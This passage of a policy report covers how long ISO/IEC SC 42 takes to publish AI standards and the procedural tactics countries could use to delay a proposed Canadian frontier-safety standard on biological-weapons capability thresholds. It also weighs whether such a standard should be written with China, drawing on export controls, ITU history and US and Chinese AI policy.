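| TS 4213 | Classification performance | Oct 2019 | Oct 2022 | 36 | Yes |
| TS 8200 | Controllability | Apr 2021 | Apr 2024 | 36 | Yes |
| TS 12791 | Unwanted bias | Oct 2021 | Oct 2024 | 36 | No |
| 42005 | Impact assessment | Apr 2022 | May 2025 | 37 | No |
| 42001 | AI management systems | Oct 2020 (project approved) | Dec 2023 | 38 | No |
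| 24668 | Big data analytics | Apr 2019 | Nov 2022 | 43 | No |
| 5338 | AI life cycle | Apr 2020 | Dec 2023 | 44 | No |
| 5339 | AI applications | Apr 2020 | Jan 2024 | 45 | No |
| 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | Oct 2019 | Aug 2023 | 46 | No |
| 5392 | Knowledge engineering | Apr 2020 | Apr 2024 | 48 | Yes |
| 5259-1 | Data quality: overview | Apr 2020 | Jul 2024 | 51 | No |
| 5259-3 | Data quality: management | Apr 2020 | Jul 2024 | 51 | No |
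| 5259-4 | Data quality: process | Apr 2020 | Jul 2024 | 51 | Yes |
| TS 6254 | Explainability | Oct 2020 | Sep 2025 | 59 | No |

The median is 43.5 months. The 12 full standards had a median of 44.5 months and the four technical specifications a median of 36, although the slowest document was a technical specification.

These figures make SC 42 look faster than it is, because they leave out unfinished projects. A transparency standard, 12792, was still unpublished 47 months after SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to launch its ballot. A classification of AI methods, begun in April 2023, has a target date of April 2027. The figures also leave out any preparation before the ballot, such as the six months that India's reliability proposal spent as a preliminary work item.

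### The shortest route

The 2026 Directives would allow a much faster standard.

| Step | Fastest route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot on the proposal | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Comments on a committee draft | Skipped | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry ballot | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot | Skipped | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 6 weeks |
| Total | 26 weeks | 44 weeks |

The Canadians could publish their biological weapons standard in six months if they started with a finished text, the experts agreed on it, and the enquiry ballot produced no technical changes. That is very unlikely while experts still disagree about the subject.

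Neither total includes drafting or the time ISO/IEC allow for paperwork between steps: six weeks to report the result of the first ballot, four to compile comments on the committee draft, 16 to finish the enquiry draft, 16 to prepare the final text and 12 to send it out. If everyone used all of this time, the usual route would take 98 weeks, or nearly two years, plus the time needed to write the text and discuss comments.

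The documents in the table went through the older, slower ballots. For a full standard, the periods for voting, translation and one round of comments totalled 48 weeks, about 11 months. That leaves more than 33 of the median 44.5 months, or three-quarters of the total, for drafting, answering comments and preparing texts, so shorter ballots can save only a small part of the time.

### Where the rest of the time goes

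Filip explained several delays in his October 2024 report on the trustworthiness group. The explainability specification, TS 6254, had "strong consensus" after its comment meetings, but the agreed changes were complicated to make, and the text then had editorial problems. The group held no meetings on it between April and October 2024 because the remaining work was mostly editing. SC 42 published the specification almost a year after Filip's report.

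Cooperation between allies caused some of the delay to two SC 42 documents. The specification on bias, TS 12791, needed a second final ballot so that the European committee JTC 21 could take part. In that ballot, 28 countries voted in favour, one against, and 11 abstained. The transparency standard lost about two months to administrative problems with its committee draft. Its drafting also had to move off ISO's online system, which couldn't handle a parallel ballot with Europe.

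Other projects had too few people working on them. The group cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had contributed anything to discuss. It held 41 online meetings in those six months, but they covered 11 subjects. Six were on human oversight and five on reliability, so even these projects met only about once a month. Most of the experts have other jobs, and a text can be delayed for weeks until one person has time to work on it.

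SC 42 is also taking on work faster than it finishes it. In the year to September 2025 it added 17 projects but published only eight documents. At that rate, its 61 active projects would take more than seven years to finish. It had published at least 12 documents in the previous year, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024). The committee has responded with training for editors and a group on best practice for new proposals.

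The subject matter also causes delay. When SC 42 started work on its terminology standard, 22989, the draft contained five definitions of artificial intelligence, and the experts had to agree on one. They had a first working draft by October 2018, but SC 42 didn't publish the standard until 2022 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2022). Agreeing on what counts as significant help with a biological weapon would probably be harder.

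### Does rivalry explain the delays?

The four Chinese-led documents in the table took a median of 42 months, against 43.5 for the other 12, which suggests that Western countries were not holding up Chinese-led work. The fairest comparison is among the six projects whose ballots SC 42 agreed to launch in April 2020. The two led by China took 48 and 51 months, and the other four took 44, 45, 51 and 51. One of the Chinese-led documents, part of the data quality series, came out at the same time as two parts led by other countries.

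Four documents are a small sample, though. The two medians would also be similar if China and other countries delayed each other's projects equally.

SC 42's technical reports are a better test, because they contain no requirements and so give rivals little to fight over, yet drafting them is still slow. The first edition of its collection of AI use cases took 31 months from project approval. The second took 30, ending when ISO/IEC (2024) was published on 8 April 2024. A report on AI's environmental effects took 33 months and one on functional safety took 45. Reports go through fewer ballots, which explains much of the difference from the 44.5 months for full standards.

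Committees on less political subjects can be slow as well. ISO/TC 154, which writes standards for trade documents, is revising a directory of the data elements used in them. It extended the schedule from 24 months to 36 because the project leader thought 24 was too short, according to ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024). This is only one case, but a rival state seems to have little to gain from delaying this directory.

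At its two plenaries in 2024, SC 42 approved ten longer timetables or extensions, none of them for a project on China's list. Six were unanimous, including four that moved projects to a 36-month timetable. Only the United Kingdom and Japan objected to any of the ten, and they were opposing the extra time.

The Chinese-led project on the risks of generative AI, TS 25568, met more opposition. Filip reported that in the separate vote on launching its proposal ballot, 23 countries voted in favour, six voted against and 11 abstained. That vote added a step, but the project went ahead. Filip didn't name the six countries or give their reasons, so they may have had ordinary doubts about the proposal.

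Ordinary causes can explain most of SC 42's delays. A deliberate delay of a month or two in one working group might still not show up in these figures, because projects led by the same country already differ by a year or more. Rivals have also had less reason to delay these 16 documents than they would have to delay the Canadian standard, because none of the 16 sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

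### How two countries could add a year

To slow the Canadian project, opponents could start by submitting many comments. ISO and IEC require the committee to respond to every comment on a committee or enquiry draft, and set no limit on how many a country can send. If opponents submitted 400 comments and the group spent five minutes on each, the work would take 33 hours, or 17 two-hour calls. At six calls every six months, the pace of the human oversight project in 2024, the comments alone would take almost a year and a half.

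The group could go much faster by handling similar comments together, accepting editorial ones without discussion, or meeting for a whole week, as delegates did for the 3,500 comments on Office Open XML. SC 42 has been trying to improve the process since 2022, when it set up a temporary group on how to run comment meetings. A flood of comments slows a project most when it already has too few active experts.

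Two P-members can also force a meeting by objecting to the plan for the next step within eight weeks. They can do this once after the comments on each committee draft and again after the enquiry ballot.

The delay depends on the type of meeting. An online working group meeting needs four weeks' notice, while a face-to-face meeting of SC 42 needs 16. Opponents who waited until the last day to disagree could therefore add 12 to 24 weeks each time.

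If the first of these meetings doesn't reach agreement, another committee draft must follow. The rules allow 12 weeks to circulate the draft, at least eight for comments and four to compile them, or 24 weeks in all. Two forced meetings and one extra draft would add 48 to 72 weeks, or 11 to 17 months. China and one partner could try this, and so could the United States and one partner against a Chinese project. But they can't insist on further drafts indefinitely, because the chair can decide that there is consensus or rely on a two-thirds vote.

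A single country can delay some decisions at meetings. The committee can decide on a late paper only if every P-member present agrees. A working group needs the same agreement from every expert present, though follow-up meetings on the same set of comments are exempt from the deadlines for papers. A single P-member can also object to a committee meeting running past its planned finishing time. The others can carry on, but they must then confirm any later decisions by correspondence. The secretariat can avoid most of these problems by sending papers on time and leaving enough room in the agenda.

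Some delay comes from comments that improve the text. If the enquiry draft passes but the committee accepts even one technical change, the draft can't go straight to publication. Preparing, distributing and voting on a final draft can then take up to 34 weeks. An opponent could cause this delay in good faith by raising a good technical point.

Appeals are less useful for delay, because they don't stop the work before the final ballot is over.

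### When delay becomes cancellation

Under the 2026 rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that takes more than 36 months to reach the approval stage, where the final vote takes place. A full standard also has to reach the enquiry stage six months before that limit, at 30 months. They can grant one extension of up to 12 months. If the Canadian project started in January 2027, it would have to reach the enquiry stage by July 2029 and the approval stage by January 2030, or January 2031 with a full extension.

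The old JTC 1 rules set a deadline for publication instead. Committees chose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months and could ask for one extension of up to nine months. If a project was about to miss a deadline, the committee could move it to the next ballot, publish it as a technical specification, request the extension or cancel it. ISO and IEC cancelled the project automatically only if the committee did none of these.

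The old deadlines were flexible in practice. Even with its nine-month extension, TS 6254 was due by 11 November 2024, but it came out on 5 September 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025). Starting the final ballot in time may have been enough to keep the project from being cancelled.

On paper, the new rules are more generous to a full standard, which can have 48 months to reach the final vote instead of 45 months to publication. They may be stricter for a specification, because the clause offers the extension only to an "International Standard project". TS 6254 seems to have become a project in February 2021 and still hadn't reached its final ballot in October 2024. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC would have cancelled it in February 2024, apparently with no extension available.

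The limit is close to SC 42's normal speed. In recent projects, about four months passed between the decision to launch the proposal ballot and the start of the project, and the final vote and publication probably took about four more. On those assumptions, five to seven of the 16 documents took more than 36 months to reach their final vote, including at least one led by China, the data quality standard 5259-4.

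With the shorter ballots, a full standard at SC 42's usual pace would reach the final vote after about 34 months. It would need the extension if opponents added 11 months, and would miss even the extended deadline if they added 17. A specification would usually reach its final vote in about 28 months, but might have no extension. Because it has no enquiry stage, opponents could force only one meeting and one extra draft. That would add eight to 11 months, just enough to get the project cancelled. The chair could prevent this by skipping the committee stage, which is optional for specifications.

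The committee manager, currently an American, requests the extension from the ISO and IEC central office. The clause doesn't require a committee vote, so China couldn't block a request for the Canadian project. A Chinese project close to its deadline would need the same manager to make the request. The manager has to act neutrally, but here too the secretariat matters more than a vote.

The Canadians could also pause the time limit for a good technical reason. If the committee manager asks for the project to be put on hold, the time laboratories spend comparing their results doesn't count towards the limit. A method for testing dangerous capabilities would benefit from this kind of trial.

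Cancellation wouldn't necessarily end the work. Before the deadline, the committee could try to publish the draft as a specification. Afterwards, the Canadians could submit a new proposal with a nearly complete text, but they would have to win the first ballot again and find four other countries still willing to send experts.

### Can a standard keep up with the models?

Frontier models change much faster than SC 42 can write standards. The committee agreed to launch the ballot on 42006, its standard for auditors, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. 42006 was one of SC 42's faster projects, but by the time it came out in July 2025, OpenAI had also released GPT-4 and its first models that reason step by step before answering. If the Canadian standard named particular test questions or a passing score, they could be out of date before the first committee draft.

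A technical specification would save a little time. With default ballots and no committee draft, it needs 26 weeks for voting and publication, compared with 44 for a full standard on the usual route. But the experts still have to write the text, and the median specification took three years under the old rules.

The quickest option is for an outside organisation to write the test first. SC 42 could then adopt it as a publicly available specification after a single eight-week ballot. Most of the drafting would happen outside SC 42, so its procedures couldn't slow that work. But the other members would have less say in the text, so some might vote against it or refuse to use it.

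The Canadians could also separate the parts of the standard that change quickly from those that don't. The standard itself could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and specify how to run a fair test and who must act on the results. A maintenance agency, which ISO and IEC can appoint for documents that need frequent changes, could keep the list of tests up to date. ISO and IEC would have to approve the agency's members and rules, and countries might fight over those as hard as they would over the original threshold.

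Revising a standard is easier than starting one because the committee doesn't need another proposal ballot, although expanding the scope takes a two-thirds vote. The committee can also begin the next edition once the current one reaches the enquiry stage, so the Canadians could settle for a modest first edition and start work on a better one before the first was published. But each new edition would have to go through the enquiry ballot, and opponents could use the same delaying tactics again.

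## Should frontier safety standards be written with China in SC 42?

Frontier safety standards should probably be written with China in SC 42, but the secret test questions that would go with them should not. A smaller group could write a first draft before SC 42 sees it, which might save the committee some drafting time. Governments and standards bodies disagree about China's involvement mainly because they fear different things. The US government worries about Chinese influence, American standards organisations worry more about American absence, and the Chinese government objects to global rules written without it.

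### The case for keeping sensitive work away from China

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) told the State and Commerce departments to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House complained that too many international efforts on AI had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It named the ITU as one of these bodies, but not ISO or IEC.

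The plan's remedy was to use the American position in standards bodies to argue for American approaches. The United States can only do that by taking part, so the plan is a better argument for sending more Americans to SC 42 than for leaving it. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies. Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argued that the administration seemed more annoyed by regulation than by China. If so, the United States might oppose the Canadian threshold for biological weapons even if China supported it.

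The argument for a separate venue is much stronger for dangerous-capability tests than for most standards. The White House assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers and security agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. China's participants in international standards work include defence research institutes and companies under American sanctions, according to Exovera. An American specialist could hardly tell them which steps in making a pathogen are hardest for a novice, or where the safeguards on a leading American model fail. Without that information, SC 42 would write a worse test. A small group of allies would have less of this problem.

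But most of the Canadian standard doesn't need that kind of secrecy, because it can leave the test questions out.

The American position hardened in 2026. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The draft warned that they could not also join China's rival framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Pax Silica is an American initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, have joined it, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both camps.

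The letter was about the two governments' coalitions, not standards committees, and the United States itself sits on SC 42 with China. A national body whose government received such a letter might still hesitate to sponsor a project with China.

OpenAI made a different proposal in September, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). It urged the US government to work with other countries, through bodies such as CAISI, on global standards for the most capable models and for AI that improves itself. The US would lead, but a standard can't be global for long without China, which would have to decide whether to accept a text that an American agency had started.

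### The case for turning up

ANSI, which casts the American vote in SC 42, wants to keep working through international bodies, with American industry leading in them. Its president, Laurie Locascio, told a meeting in Denver in July 2026 that voluntary standards led by American industry were essential for AI to spread, according to a Chinese-language newsletter from ANSI (2026).

ANSI also works with smaller groups of countries to prepare for the larger committees. In June it signed an agreement with Singapore's enterprise agency to cooperate on standards for AI and other new technologies. In July it held a forum with South Korea, where speakers called for closer cooperation between the two countries' experts in SC 42. ANSI has also kept ties with China through the Pacific Area Standards Congress, a regional association of standards bodies. It led the writing of the association's five-year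 plan, and the next annual meeting will be in Wuhan in May 2027.

Exovera found that the vast majority of industry experts and other participants thought ISO and IEC had strong enough safeguards to stop any one actor from gaining outsized influence "in a systemic way". But these people have an interest in defending a system they work in, and a country such as China could still have a lot of influence over a single document. Exovera itself recommended carefully monitoring the JTC 1 subcommittees and working groups that deal with emerging technologies.

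One can also distrust China's intentions and still want the United States to take part. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese AI rules contain the Communist Party's political preferences. They expect that as those rules spread, exporting will become easier for Chinese companies and more expensive for American ones. But they call it short-sighted for Washington to stand aside while Beijing takes the lead. They are worried about AI governance in general, including at the United Nations, where the United States has been more reluctant to take part than in SC 42.

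European absence is a smaller concern for now, since EU countries lead nearly half of SC 42's working groups. But Europe's few experts on AI testing may become too busy with the separate standards for the AI Act to take part in SC 42.

### What happened when Americans stopped talking

The best evidence that absence does harm comes from American export controls. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Sharing technical information can count as an export, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished design at a meeting with Huawei risked breaking the law.

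The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* describes what followed. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls.)

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the list; six days later, a temporary licence allows some work with it on 5G standards |
| June 2020 | Companies can share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations |
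| September 2022 | The exemption covers many other listed organisations and some encryption technology |
| July 2024 | The exemption applies whichever end-user rule covers the organisation, and includes work on standards already published |

The first exemptions didn't solve the problem. American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies because other organisations on the list were taking part, and their lawyers weren't sure what the rules allowed. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The government had meanwhile added more than 400 organisations to the list under provisions that the 2022 exemption didn't cover.

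The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2024 that giving up American participation in standards work was a far greater security threat than sharing low-level technology with listed organisations. Much of its evidence came from companies and industry groups, which usually want looser controls. But the bureau's job is to restrict exports, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm its own rules had done.

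One commenter warned that if standards bodies shut out large listed companies, those companies might develop competing standards and not disclose the security flaws they found. The same could happen with AI. A Chinese developer that found a way around a common safeguard would have less reason to tell American developers if it had no part in the standard.

The exemption is narrow enough to affect the Canadian project. It covers technology that is not on the US control list, or that is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, plus certain encryption technology. It does not cover unpublished technology that the United States controls because it could help make biological weapons. Work on a new standard must also be intended for publication, so a secret annex of test questions might not qualify. An American could explain to a Chinese colleague how to compare novices who have a model with novices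 who don't, but might need a licence to discuss the laboratory steps the novices attempt.

The wider controls could soon become stricter. In September 2025 the United States extended them to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Under the 2024 exemption, low-level technology shared for standards work should remain outside the controls even if the suspension ends. But cautious lawyers have kept engineers out of discussions before and could do so again.

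### China's case for universal standards

China's government presents itself as the defender of the existing international bodies. In July 2025, three days after the American plan, it published its own 13-point plan. It proposed to support dialogue between national standards bodies, use ISO, IEC and the ITU, and speed up standards on security, industrial uses and ethics, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). It also called for global coordination on testing AI risks and responding to incidents, as PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* noted. Both subjects would belong in a frontier safety standard.

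Chinese officials have continued to make this case. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI development to be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In November China's market regulator described its international AI standards as global public goods, Xinhua reported. China responded to the State Department's draft letter by saying that forcing countries to choose sides would hinder global progress and serve nobody's interests, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

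But China has also created its own venue. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for its World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the organisation had 38 members a month later. China proposed it as a complement to the United Nations. If SC 42 rejected China's proposals, or Western countries moved frontier safety work elsewhere, China could ask this organisation to endorse a different test.

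China's principles might also make it reluctant to accept the Canadian threshold. In its July 2026 position paper on cyber governance, China defended every country's right to "independently choose" how it develops digital technology. A Chinese delegate could cite that right to argue that each government should set its own threshold.

One good argument for including China doesn't depend on trusting its government. Cheap Chinese models with open weights are spreading quickly, and Wong and Fedasiuk warn that they create security risks. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, and anyone who can download a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. If five companies have models good enough to help and four of them follow the Canadian standard, the standard may prevent much less than 80% of the danger.

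Chinese companies may not follow a standard even if Chinese experts help write it. By mid-2025 China had adopted very few of SC 42's documents. Still, Chinese companies would be more likely to follow a standard that Chinese developers helped write than one they first saw when an American official demanded that they comply.

### Do Chinese experts speak for the state or for their companies?

If Chinese experts mainly represent their companies, their objections to the Canadian standard will probably resemble those of American developers, and better drafting could deal with many of them. If they mainly represent the state, agreement may depend on relations between Beijing and Washington.

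Exovera gives evidence for both views. It describes China's approach to international standards as led by the state and ultimately by the Communist Party, but it found a "byzantine" collection of departments with overlapping instructions rather than a single strategy. Participants include commercial companies such as Tencent and Huawei as well as state research institutes. A Huawei engineer might support a proposal because a ministry wants it, because Huawei has a patent in the area, or because it is a good idea, and other delegates usually couldn't tell which.

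Whether to write a standard with China probably depends on its subject. Few officials in Beijing will care about the definition of a classification error. They would care much more about test results that could serve as intelligence on China's best models, and American officials would be just as protective of results on American models. The Canadians could help by having each country's own institute keep the detailed results and report only whether a model had crossed the threshold.

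China's record in the ITU is the main reason to suspect a coordinated national campaign. Exovera found that China has a disproportionate and growing share of the contributions and projects in the ITU's standards branch. It dominates by submitting large numbers of proposals and filling leadership posts, often uncontested ones. Industry associations and think tanks repeatedly named the ITU as the place where Chinese state influence was strongest.

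SC 42's rules make that method much less effective. The ITU's full members are governments, but companies can also join and submit proposals under their own names. An ITU study group can take on a new subject by agreement at a meeting, so ten Chinese companies with ten proposals can change its programme. In SC 42 the same companies would normally have to go through one national body with one vote, and each proposal would need support and experts from other countries. The ITU record is therefore useful evidence of China's aims but poor evidence of what it could achieve in SC 42.

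China is stronger in the ITU than in any other standards body, but other countries still have influence there. Exovera reports that South Korean and Japanese members compete with China for influence in some subjects. The United States puts far less effort into the ITU than China does, yet when it chose to, it has worked with partners to stop practices it disliked. If participating can limit China's influence in the ITU, it should work better in SC 42, where China is weaker.

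### Do the two countries mean the same thing by safety?

China and the United States agree about some dangers, but "AI safety" covers more in China. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China has so far treated model safety mainly as protecting the regime. For example, the "content safety" category in a state think tank's AI Safety Benchmark includes territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies, so a model could fail for giving the wrong answer about a border.

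Suppose the Canadian draft required developers to test for "harmful output". The Canadians would mean instructions for making a pathogen, while a Chinese official might also mean criticism of the government. Both countries could approve the same sentence and then run different tests. This could be worse than an open disagreement, because a company could use an international standard to justify political censorship.

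The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* similarly calls for international AI governance that reflects American values. Many national bodies would not vote for that or for Chinese rules on content. The Canadians could avoid both problems by naming only the dangers they meant, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks.

The two governments seem to share an interest in preventing those dangers. A pathogen could spread to both countries wherever someone released it, and neither government wants criminals to have a model that can break into its banks. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials began a week of talks on coordinating AI safety. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes the two countries as exploring ways to manage the technology's risks while they compete over models, chips and supply chains.

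Talking is weak evidence of commitment, though, and Wong and Fedasiuk point to a view that China's engagement so far has been more about appearances than results. Work in SC 42 could provide some evidence either way, and the United States could be judged by the same kind of evidence. If China sent qualified people to write a test for biological risk and then let its own developers use the test, that would be hard to dismiss as being for show. If it sent only diplomats, or its experts kept trying to add political content, other countries would find out before they had given much away.

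### An early standard or a universal one?

A small group of developers and allied governments could probably agree on a test sooner than SC 42 could. American companies still have the most capable models, so they are likely to reach a dangerous capability first. A standard that covered only those companies could be very useful until a developer outside the group caught up.

Suppose the group finishes its standard in 12 months and an outside developer catches up after 24. At SC 42's median speed, a universal standard would take about 44 months. If work on it started at the same time as the smaller group's, a dangerous model would be on the market for about 20 months before any standard covered its developer. If SC 42 waited for the group to finish before starting, the gap would be about 32 months. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that if a smaller group writes a narrow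 standard, work on the universal one should start early rather than wait.

Heads of American standards organisations said in Denver that companies often take much longer to adopt a standard than committees take to write it, according to ANSI. They recommended preparing training and certification while a standard is still being developed. This helps the case for including Chinese developers from the start, because they could begin preparing before the final vote. It also means a quick agreement among allies might not change much if nobody had trained the testers.

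American industry has started to discuss what a frontier standard might contain. Speakers at the Denver meeting included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. One panel discussed how capability thresholds, together with careful descriptions of possible attackers, could be used in place of harm data that does not yet exist. The panellists also discussed how to write requirements general enough to last as models change. The Canadians would need to solve both problems.

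### Writing the first draft outside SC 42

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is testing a way to combine early drafting with international approval, using what it calls "zero drafts". NIST chooses a topic with public input, publishes an outline and then a full draft, revises the draft in response to comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, describes the project in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as explicitly meant to feed into formal standards work.

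Neither of the first two drafts is a frontier safety standard. One covers how developers should document models and datasets for the public, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026. The other, still only an outline, is a general framework for testing and evaluating AI that won't concentrate on specific methods. NIST had announced the project by March 2025 but did not publish the first full draft until July 2026, so preparation alone took 16 months.

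A zero draft can satisfy people who disagree about China. Americans who distrust international committees would get to write the first version. ANSI and the companies it represents would still get a standard from a recognised body, and if that body were SC 42, China could propose changes and vote. NIST expects standards bodies to alter its drafts, so it isn't asking other countries to approve a finished American text. China might still see the process as an attempt to settle the important questions before it could take part. A sponsor that had spent a year negotiating with its allies might also be unwilling to reopen the threshold.

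Comments on NIST's drafts become part of the public record, unlike comments on SC 42's drafts. The Canadians could copy NIST by publishing a draft that set out the duty to test, the threshold and the safeguards, and asking Chinese and American developers to comment before the first ballot. National testing institutes would keep the questions about pathogens. If SC 42 later published a standard without the threshold, anyone could spot the omission by comparing it with the Canadian draft, though they still wouldn't know which country had asked for the change.
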